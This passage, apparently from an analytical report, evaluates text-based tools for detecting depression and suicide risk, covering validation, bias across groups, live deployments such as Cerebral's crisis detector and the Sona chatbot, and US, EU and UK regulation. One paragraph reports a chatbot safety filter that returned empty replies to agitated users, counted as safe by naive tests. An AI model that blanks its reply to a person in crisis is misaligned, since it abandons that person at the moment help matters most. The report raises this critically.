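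Low and colleagues cite a text measure of paranoia that correlated positively with clinicians' ratings of paranoia and negatively with anxiety and depression. An experiment gives stronger evidence than such correlations, because two measures can share the same errors. For a measure of momentary anxiety, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a relaxing or a stressful task, ask them to write about how they feel, and test whether the two groups' scores differ.

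### Adding to a two-minute questionnaire

Patients can complete the PHQ-9 in about two minutes, so the tool has to offer something that the questionnaire does not. A high correlation with the PHQ-9 would not show that it does, because a tool that reproduced the score perfectly would add no information. Basic facts about a person can also account for much of a tool's performance, as age and gender did in *Head versus heart*.

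The closest evidence in Morales Gil and colleagues' review comes from a study in which 467 people answered open-ended questions and completed the PHQ-9 again three weeks later. The sentiment of their answers predicted how their depression would develop, whether they began with minimal or mild to moderate symptoms. Human and ChatGPT ratings of sentiment predicted this about equally well, but LIWC word counts did not. The answers therefore seem to contain something that the first questionnaire missed. However, people in the same symptom band can still have quite different PHQ-9 scores, and the analysis found associations within a single sample without testing predictions on new people. Matar and colleagues' work with adolescents is consistent with this result, but it concerned the current impact of depression.

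The clinic can test added value by building two models to predict whether a patient's next PHQ-9 score will be at least five points higher. The first uses the latest PHQ-9 score, the recent trend and basic facts from the record. The second uses all of this plus the text score. Both models then make predictions for new patients, and the clinic compares their net benefit:

net benefit = correct alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)

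The threshold t sets how many false alerts the clinic would accept for one correct alert. Suppose the test covers 1,000 patient-weeks, 60 of which end in worsening, and t is 0.115:

| Model | Alerts | Correct | False | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and record | 150 | 33 | 117 | 17.8 |
| The same, plus text | 150 | 39 | 111 | 24.6 |

In this hypothetical example, adding text is equivalent to gaining about seven correct alerts per 1,000 patient-weeks with no extra false alerts. The clinic can weigh that gain against the cost of the software and the loss of privacy.

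A fair comparison with the questionnaire also has to account for how recent the information is. The tool may be analyzing messages from Tuesday night when the latest PHQ-9 is five days old, so part of the gain may come from newer information. A short questionnaire sent to the patient's phone midweek might produce the same gain. The tool's main advantage may be with patients who ignore questionnaires but still write messages, so the test must include them and use an interview or telephone call to establish how they are.

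### Language, ethnicity and age

For years, use of the word "I" seemed to be one of the most dependable signs of depression in text. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a 2021 review, cites a meta-analysis suggesting that the association was weak but the same across ages, genders and types of text.

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the use of "I", "me" and "my" was related to depression in 868 Black and White Facebook users in the United States. The two groups were equal in size and similar in age and gender, and everyone had completed the PHQ-9. White participants with more severe depression used these words more often, but among Black participants their use was unrelated to depression. The same difference appeared for five groups of words about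 negative feelings, including self-criticism and not belonging.

Rai and colleagues then trained separate models on similar amounts of text from each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores:

| Training text | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

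Even a model trained only on Black participants' text did badly for Black participants, so the usual remedy for a biased model, training it on more text from the neglected group, would probably not help here. Black participants may express depression in ways that the researchers did not measure, such as tone of voice, or they may reveal less of it on Facebook. Lowering the alert threshold for Black patients would not help either, because the model would still rank them just as poorly. Black participants also used "I" more often overall, so a model that relied on the word would tend to overestimate their depression.

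The marker also depends on language. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person singular pronouns did not play an important role. The researchers suggest that depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese writers also use these pronouns to show closeness to the reader. Korean speakers often drop pronouns too, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no significant link between "I" and severity among Korean patients with bipolar disorder, though the disorder itself may also have weakened the link. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a tool validated in English will work on translated messages.

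Gender can cause similar errors in a model. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that krisenchat users who wrote "I" more often were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms, but female and gender-diverse users also wrote it more often than male users. Thomas and colleagues compared only female users, so their results may not apply to boys and men.

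Evidence about age is thinner, partly because different sources of text attract different age groups. Three-quarters of the users of Crisis Text Line, which supplied Low and colleagues' conversations, are under 25. A model trained on those conversations has few examples from pensioners, while one trained on older adults' text could misclassify messages containing teenage slang such as "kms". Morales Gil and colleagues cite research in which the relationship between depression and behaviour recorded by devices varied by age, race and socioeconomic group, but that research did not concern text.

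For each group, the clinic should report the number of people and cases, sensitivity, specificity, calibration and the share of patients who received "no estimate", with margins of error. With only 20 cases in a group, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. If the tool fails in one group, or the clinic has too few patients to tell, staff should follow those patients with questionnaires and calls so that they don't get less attention than other patients.

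### Reporting and judging a study

Three guidelines help readers find these weaknesses. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. They include the data source, the outcome definition, the sample size, the treatment of missing data, and performance in important subgroups. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely a study reports these items.

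*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study, and whether the rest apply depends on the study's design and task. The additions cover details such as the exact model version and the prompts. Kallstenius and colleagues' correction shows that such details can change a result by 14 percentage points.

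A completely reported study can still have flawed methods, so readers also need a way to judge those methods. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has separate assessments for developing a model and for evaluating it. It has 16 questions about the quality of development and 18 about the risk of bias in evaluation, according to a guide by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). The questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Readers also judge whether the participants, predictors and outcome match their own intended use.

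Kallstenius and colleagues' paper would do well on much of the reporting checklist because it describes the split by post, the early translation and the missing author identifiers, but those facts would count against it in an assessment of bias. Even without them, the paper would apply poorly to the invented clinic, because its participants were forum users and its outcome was the category of a post rather than a change in a patient's symptoms.

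## Testing the tool in a live service

Tests on stored messages don't involve the people who will use the tool. In a working clinic, the message feed can fail, psychologists can ignore alerts, and patients can decline to answer the phone. A clinic can look for these problems in three stages, starting with the one that changes least for patients.

### Silent running, supervised use and a controlled trial

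| Stage | What happens at the invented clinic | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool scores messages as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores | Whether the software copes with live messages, how accurate and well calibrated it is on new cases, and how many alerts to expect | What psychologists would do with the alerts |
| Supervised use | A few psychologists receive alerts while researchers watch closely | How quickly staff respond, how much work the alerts create, which errors are dangerous, and how patients react to a call | Whether patients do better than they would have without the tool |
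| Controlled trial | Chance decides which alerts reach a psychologist | Whether alerts change decisions or patients' symptoms | Whether the result holds in other clinics and for later versions of the tool |

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* describes a silent test of a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The model uses health records, not online text. From 2019, it calculated a patient's risk at the start of routine visits, but clinicians saw no alerts. The results later helped the hospital plan a randomised trial. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report that they expected about 15 patients a week in each of the trial's two groups and included about 12 visits a week in each.

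Silent running raises an ethical problem, because the software may give a high score to someone in danger without anyone seeing it. Patients at the invented clinic are no worse off, since staff still read every message within one working day. A service without that safeguard should have someone check the highest scores each day, even if the test is then no longer fully silent.

For supervised use, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, provide a checklist called DECIDE-AI. They compare early clinical evaluation to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before a large trial. The checklist's 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, cover whether the tool is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. Researchers may choose their own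 study design, but must describe current practice, the intended patients and users, and the tool's planned place in care. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the guideline's developers omitted interpretability because a tool's clinical value may not depend on it, and users' trust because researchers have no accepted way to measure it.

CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials and adds 14 items to the general checklist for trial reports (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, how they selected its input, what they did when the input was poor or missing, and how the output contributed to decisions. They must also analyse the tool's errors. The invented clinic would therefore have to report what happened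 to patients whose messages were too short for an estimate.

### A crisis detector at Cerebral

The crisis detector CMD-1 is one of the few text tools with detailed published results from live care. Cerebral, an American online mental health company, put it into use in October 2022. The company had more than 200,000 patients, who could write to their care teams about appointments, medication or anything else. Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Cerebral, wanted the tool to find messages about suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. They also counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises.

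The system worked in four steps:

1. A filter searched each message for 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" and "hopelessness". Messages without a match went no further.
2. A logistic regression scored the remaining messages. Its features were phrases of one to five words, and a phrase counted for more if it was rare in other messages.
3. Every ten minutes, a script collected the new messages and posted those above the alert threshold to a Slack channel, with the time and a link to the patient's record.
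4. A crisis specialist read each post and pressed a button to mark it as "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged".

Staff continued to handle the other messages in the usual way, so the tool could move a message forward but could not hide it.

The labellers found only 17 crisis messages among 596 chosen at random from those that had passed the filter, so the researchers also used Cerebral's log of known crises. They labelled what the patients involved had written in the seven days before each crisis. This added 606 messages, 365 of them labelled as crises. They used 60% of the combined set for training and the other 40% for the first test.

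### Why the live results looked better

| | Stored messages | Live messages, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 32% | About 0.55% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 98% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

The model's predictive value almost doubled in live use, even though crises were nearly 60 times rarer than in the stored messages. Predictive value normally falls when cases become rarer. On the stored messages, the model had flagged 88% of the non-crises, so its alerts were hardly better than picking messages at random.

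Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences between the non-crisis messages in the two sets. Many of the stored ones came from patients who were about to have a crisis, such as one who wrote "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". The live ones were more often like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone", which is easy to classify.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed non-crises from the live data until crises were as common as in the stored set. The AUC fell to 0.82, which they took as confirmation. But AUC compares one crisis with one non-crisis at a time, so removing non-crises at random should leave it about the same. The paper's wording suggests that they removed only "true negatives", the messages the tool had correctly not flagged. That would keep every false alarm in the data and lower the AUC whatever the real reason for the difference.

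Harder non-crises could still account for much of the gap in AUC, but they cannot explain the rise in specificity from 12% to 97%. About 70% of the labelled non-crises came from the random sample, so they were the same kind of message the model scored in live use. The paper reports a threshold of 0.01 for both tests, but it also reports a median score of 0.019 for live non-crises, so that threshold would have flagged more than half of them. Either the live system used a higher threshold or one of the published numbers is wrong.

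The live specificity of 97% is also mislabelled, because it fits only the messages that passed the filter. The tool found about 540 crises, and 66% of its alerts were correct, so it must have raised about 280 false alarms. That is 3% of the roughly 9,200 non-crisis messages that passed the filter, but only 0.3% of the 101,900 that patients sent. The specificity of the whole system was therefore about 99.7%, in line with the daily figures of 99.4 to 99.9% elsewhere in the paper. If it had been 97%, staff would have received about 3,000 false alarms in the month, and only about 15% of alerts would have been correct.

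### Missed crises and shorter waits

The paper gives conflicting counts of the crises that the filter stopped, with 28 in a table and four in the text. In those four, patients used phrases missing from the filter's list, such as "tired of being alive". The filter's reported negative predictive value of 99.996% is consistent with a count of four. If 28 is correct, the filter let through about 95% of crises instead of 99%, and the whole system found about 93% instead of 97%.

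Either count could be too low, because the researchers learned of a missed crisis only if a member of staff noticed the message and passed it to a specialist. Cerebral's rules required staff to pass on such messages, and the researchers assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. If staff had overlooked a crisis in just one in 1,000 unflagged messages, the tool would have missed about 100 more, and its sensitivity would have been about 82%. Clinicians could have checked this by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. If they had read 3,000 and found no crisis, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged messages contained one.

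The specialists who labelled the alerts also knew that the tool had flagged the messages. This matters most for messages like "I'm so depressed", which they might otherwise have treated as routine.

After the launch, the median time from a patient sending a flagged message to a specialist reviewing it was between 8 and 13 minutes each day. Before the launch, Cerebral took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages, according to an internal analysis. These figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one is an average that seems to cover chat messages in general, and a few messages left over a weekend can add hours to an average without changing the median. The newer measurement also ended when the specialist pressed a button, rather than when they replied to the patient.

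The study had no control group, so other changes at Cerebral, such as more crisis staff, could have contributed to the faster reviews. Still, specialists seem unlikely to have reviewed most flagged messages within 15 minutes by taking every message in order of arrival. The tool probably did bring urgent messages forward, even if it doesn't account for the whole drop from nine hours to ten minutes.

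Almost all of the remaining delay came from the software. Specialists typically reviewed a post within a minute, but posts took 8 to 11 minutes to appear, partly because they waited an average of five minutes for the next run of the script. Running the script every minute would have saved more time than hiring another specialist.

### Sona and the people nobody could reach

After staff read an alert, they still have to reach the patient. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied this step with Sona, a mental health chatbot, in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. They list affiliations with the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the clinical affairs department of Digital Therapeutics, Inc., which appears to be the company behind Sona.

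In the second phase of the study, in July 2026, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety completed a PHQ-9 and used Sona for 30 days. The system alerted a clinician if a participant scored above zero on the PHQ-9's last question, about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, or if a conversation contained a sign of suicidal thoughts or danger. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked the whole transcript for these signs, but only after the conversation had ended.

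| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts, from 172 people | 284 |
| Alerts after which a clinician made contact, with 73 people | 98 |
| Completed assessments of suicide risk | 71 |
| Assessments that found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt | 41 |
| Safety plans | 16 |
| Assessments that found acute risk | 1 |

The questionnaire triggered 234 alerts, and conversations triggered only 50. Most of the study's results therefore concern a standard question with fixed answers, which needs no language model.

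Clinicians began trying to reach people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but Glasner and colleagues could calculate this for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The clinicians worked around the clock from Monday to Friday. Participants filled in the questionnaire during those hours but could talk to Sona at any time. Eight of the 50 conversation alerts came at the weekend, when no clinician was on duty.

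Although outreach was fast, clinicians reached only 42% of the people with an alert, up from 31% in an earlier phase without text messages. Of the 98 successful contacts, 58 were by telephone, 28 by text message, five by email and seven by a method not specified in the record. More than half of the people clinicians never reached kept talking to Sona, so the chatbot might be able to ask them to answer the phone.

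The one acute case shows why a clinic cannot assume that people who don't answer are safe. This participant's first questionnaire triggered an alert, but they did not answer calls, emails or text messages. A month later, a second questionnaire triggered another alert, and this time the participant replied by text message, describing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, and police visited the participant, who denied any intention to die and did not go to hospital.

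One acute case in 71 assessments is 1.4%, but with so few assessments the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 7.6%. The clinicians assessed only 53 of the 172 people, and those who avoided assessment may have been at higher or lower risk than those assessed.

Glasner and colleagues also tested the conversation detector on simulated dialogues from a companion to CRADLE Bench, the crisis benchmark by Byun and colleagues. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 others. The experts had seen no warning signs, even weaker ones, in any of those 309. The specificity of 99.4% therefore applies to clear cases, but clinicians spend much of their time on unclear ones.

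A perfect score on 58 cases also leaves room for misses. If a detector's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it finds all 58 is s multiplied by itself 58 times:

| True sensitivity | Chance of finding 58 out of 58 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 31% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The result makes a sensitivity of 90% very unlikely, but a detector with 95% sensitivity would still find every case in about 5% of tests of this size. The usual 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 93.8%.

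In the live study, clinicians looked for missed cases only among people who had triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, and found none. A conversation detector is most useful for people who answer "not at all" on the questionnaire but then tell Sona something different. Nobody checked these people's conversations unless they had triggered an alert.

Seven participants gave interviews about the experience. They generally appreciated hearing from a person, but the call surprised several of them, including some who remembered the notice that a clinician might call. One suggested a separate page at sign-up that plainly says a clinician might call, and another wanted to know how soon to expect a call. The invented clinic's consent form already mentions calls, but it could add when to expect one.

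### Chatbots with nobody on call

Widely used general-purpose chatbots typically have no clinician to receive an alert. When such a chatbot detects a crisis, its reply is the only response, so failing to mention help in the reply is like failing to send an alert.

In October 2026, TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. Rein and colleagues published similar findings the same month, but the details make them look less stark. They gave 25 models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step towards help that clinicians had specified. The rate ranged from 16% for the best model to 70% for the worst.

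When a model left out a step, it often still gave partial advice. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Some models also mentioned help early in a conversation but left it out of the final reply, which may be the one a user acts on.

A separate safety filter can make things worse. One model in the test returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34% when the user was becoming more agitated but under 1% when the conversation was about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored all of these empty replies as successes.

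Language models still struggle with indirect signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes role plays by the company Mpathic in which six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) found that five older or smaller models also struggled with indirect signs when replying to 2,046 single messages. Another language model graded those replies, so the exact scores depend partly on its judgement.

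Simulations cannot show how often such failures happen among real users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 live conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, with the users' consent. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model searched each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it found something that Ash's own detector had missed, psychologists read the conversation. They found no case of suicide risk in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm after which it had failed to do so.

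This search for missed cases was better than Cerebral's or Sona's because it did not depend on an earlier alert or on staff noticing a problem. However, psychologists never saw conversations that both the detector and the searching model had missed. In the second half of the sample, they read only conversations that the model had flagged in at least three of its four searches. The researchers therefore describe their failure rate as a lower bound. They measured success by whether Ash displayed crisis resources, and did not report whether people used them.

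### What randomised trials of alerts have measured

A controlled trial can separate the effect of alerts from that of other changes. Walsh and colleagues ran such a trial in three of Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, where staff do not routinely ask about suicide. Their model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographics. If the estimated risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either an icon beside the patient's details or the same icon plus a window that interrupted their work.

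| | Interrupting window | Icon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The window had more effect, but clinicians still declined or ignored it in more than half of the visits. Only about half of those who said they would assess the patient recorded an assessment. In the previous year, before either alert existed, clinicians had recorded an assessment in 8% of similar visits. A passive icon may therefore be no better than no alert, which matters for any text tool that only adds a coloured score to the patient's record.

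The trial measured what clinicians did and was too small to show whether patients were safer. The hospital's records contained no suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after a visit. But the model's average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 20 attempts. The records may be missing attempts treated at other hospitals, but such a large gap suggests the predicted risks were much too high for these patients.

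Testing whether alerts prevent suicide attempts would take a very large trial. If 1% of patients made an attempt during the study and alerts prevented a quarter of those attempts, the trial would need about 22,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Symptoms change more often, so they are easier to study.

The published studies of CMD-1 and Sona do not show whether their alerts helped patients. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure patients' health, but they suggest that later studies measure hospital admissions and emergency visits. Glasner and colleagues repeated the questionnaire after 30 days. Of the 83 people who had reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again, 45 no longer did, but 50 others did not complete the second questionnaire. The study also had no comparison group, and the improvement may not be due to the alerts, because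 people often enter a study at a bad moment and then feel better without any help.

### A live test for the invented clinic

The clinic expects about 60 alerts a week at a threshold of 0.115, of which 16 should be correct. Its live test could run as follows:

| Stage | Plan | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 12 weeks | The frozen tool scores about 4,800 messages. Patients complete a PHQ-9 before each session whether or not the tool flagged them | No more than 60 alerts a week, calibration close to that on stored messages, and no group of patients with much lower sensitivity |
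| Supervised use, 8 weeks | The duty psychologists receive alerts. A researcher logs every response and interviews patients who received a call | Staff answer at least 90% of alerts within two working hours, reach most patients the same day, and keep reading the messages without an alert |
| Controlled trial | At a patient's first alert, chance decides whether psychologists see that patient's alerts. Other messages follow the ordinary one-day route | A planned difference in PHQ-9 scores after 12 weeks |

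Because every patient completes the PHQ-9, the clinic can count the cases the tool misses without relying on staff to report them. In both groups of the trial, messages that explicitly state suicidal intent should go straight to a psychologist.

The clinic can calculate how many patients the trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two averages:

patients in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

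If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 and the alerts lower the average score by two points, each group needs about 141 patients, or about 176 if one in five drops out.

That estimate is probably too hopeful, because only about a quarter of the clinic's alerts are correct. If a call lowers the score by two points for patients who are getting worse and does nothing for the others, the average benefit is half a point. The trial then needs 16 times as many patients, or about 2,260 in each group before allowing for dropouts. At a threshold of 0.30, nearly half of the alerts would be correct and about 700 patients in each group would be enough, but the tool would miss more people. Several clinics would have to run such a trial together, all using the same frozen version of the tool.

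## Moving from research prototype to routine care

A trial protocol covers the hypothetical clinic's tool only while the trial lasts. Before using the tool in routine care, the clinic has to know whether the law treats it as a medical device. In the United States, that depends partly on whether psychologists can check the reasons for the tool's output and how quickly they have to act.

### The United States

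The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, a group that includes psychologists. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the conditions. Exempt software must do all of the following:

- avoid analysing medical images or signals from tests and sensors
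- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines
- support a professional's decision without issuing a specific diagnosis or directive
- let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software

Software that analyzes text is less likely to fall under the FDA's rule about signals than software that analyzes voice. The FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from recorded coughs or sentences as a device, and would presumably treat a tool that detects depression from someone's voice the same way. Messages in which patients describe their symptoms to a clinic seem to qualify as medical information. The time a message was sent and its rate of first-person pronouns are harder to justify as medical information, because the FDA expects accepted sources to support an input's relevance to care.

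The review condition gives explanations legal weight. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the tool's purpose, its inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and how well it performed. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing information. The clinic's screen, with its quotations and its "unknown" column, does much of this. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies remains a device because users cannot see the full study reports or find out which studies best match the patient. The clinic would likewise have to give its psychologists more than quotations, including the tool's validation results and how it performed in the groups where it did badly.

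Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can lose the exemption because, according to the FDA, it fails the review condition: the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical"; the examples give some idea of its meaning. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical information, but it does if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device, and so is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure.

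By analogy, a suicide-crisis alert is almost certainly a device, while a dated summary for next week's appointment has a good chance of exemption. The clinic's alert is somewhere between them, because two working hours is enough time to read a message and a record, but predicting that a patient is getting worse resembles the heart-failure example. The clinic should ask the FDA before relying on the exemption. It should also not show patients the estimate, because software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

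### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers advice on a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, so the advice applies only indirectly to a tool that reads messages for a psychologist. Committee members wanted trials to report how often a device misses signs of danger, to use a better comparison than a waiting list, and to measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. After launch, they wanted developers to watch for changes in performance over time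 (drift). The summary adds that patients should agree with their clinician beforehand on what will happen if their symptoms worsen.

The committee was far more worried about a version that would diagnose depression without a clinician. It would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which members did not think AI systems could do reliably at the time. A tool that leaves the judgement to a psychologist avoids much of this objection, as long as the psychologist has time to make that judgement.

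### The European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for tools whose reasons a clinician can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in all these classes. A health institution that builds a tool only for its own patients faces lighter requirements, but it must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs, and it cannot pass the tool on to another organisation.

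The need for a notified body also makes a device "high-risk" under the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Developers of high-risk systems must give users enough information to interpret the output, and must design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. The European Parliament (2026) adopted an amendment on 16 June 2026 that postponed these duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

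| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 without delay. This duty matters most for chatbots and less for the clinic, whose patients write to people. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. The Act defines emotion recognition by biometric data such as faces and voices, which excludes the wording of a message, but a tool that also analysed typing rhythm could fall under it.

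Developers cannot simply wait for 2028. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that would let developers show compliance. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, warns in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that governments have made little progress in designating bodies for AI assessments. Device law may also change, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify it. Parliament's health committee has approved a revised version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the proposal is not yet law.

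### Health data and automated decisions

Messages about a patient's mental health are health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The clinic needs a specific legal ground to process them, such as providing care or the patient's explicit consent, and should assess the privacy risks before it starts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for some data processing to detect bias. This could help developers check a model's accuracy for each ethnic group.

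Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The clinic avoids this restriction if a psychologist reads the message and makes a real decision. But in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The clinic would come close to this if its psychologists called everyone above the threshold and ignored everyone below it. In 2025, the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result. A formula is not enough for this, and a faithful list of the symptoms and sentences that raised a score would be a much better explanation than a table of weights.

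American clinics must follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and stricter federal rules for substance use treatment records. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends running an open model inside the institution so that patients' words never reach an outside company. Using a hosted model may also be lawful, but the clinic needs a contract with privacy guarantees.

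### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, a product's status depends on whether it has a medical purpose, such as monitoring a condition, and whether it does more than simple tasks like displaying information. A tool that scores messages for signs of worsening depression meets both criteria, even if its maker calls it a wellbeing product.

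Britain's rules for classifying medical devices are older than the EU's. They can place software in class I, where makers certify their own products, even when the EU would require an outside assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes, so a buyer should check a product's current class instead of relying on an old certificate. UK data protection law remains close to the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general limits on automated decisions but kept strict limits on decisions based on health data.

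### The operating procedure

The clinic's statement of intended use already sets the hours of cover and the two-hour limit. Staff also need rules for the days when something goes wrong:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| An alert arrives | The software opens a task in the patient's record, with a link to the message. It matches patients by record number, never by name |
| Responders | The rota names a duty psychologist and a deputy for every hour of cover |
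| Nobody opens the alert | It goes to the deputy after 60 minutes and to the clinical lead after 90 |
| The patient does not answer | The psychologist rings twice, an hour apart, and sends a text message. The treating psychologist tries again the next working day. If the message or the record suggests danger, staff follow the patient's safety plan the same day |
| The software fails | Staff receive a notice if no messages arrive for two working hours. A message that the model could not process shows "no estimate" |
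| Documentation | The psychologist notes the decision and the reason for it. The system stores the estimate, the explanation on the screen, the threshold, the model version and the time of each step |

Saha and Edgcomb likewise advise teams to flag malformed model output for review instead of letting it pass to the next step, where it might be mistaken for a low score.

The task belongs in the patient's record because a separate inbox is easy to forget. Even there, too many alerts will lose their effect. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisers that people often ignore frequent ones.

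### Staffing a service day and night

A committee member at the same meeting asked how to stop companies from promising a "human in the loop" and then hiring too few people. Chase Chick, who runs the company Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The number needed depends on how long a delay patients can tolerate.

Suppose a regional service answers messages for several clinics around the clock. It receives 1,200 messages a day, and the tool flags 5% of them, or 60. Reading the message and the record and writing a note takes ten minutes per alert. Half of the alerts also lead to a 15-minute phone call, so the average alert takes 17.5 minutes and a day's alerts take 17.5 hours of work.

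One responder on duty at all times would seem to be plenty, since that provides 24 hours. But alerts arrive irregularly, and some will come in while the responder is on the phone. If alerts arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = average review time × b / (1 − b)

Here b is the share of the time that the responder is busy. At 17.5 hours out of 24, b is 0.73 and the average wait is 47 minutes. The table adds the result for two responders, which needs a longer formula:

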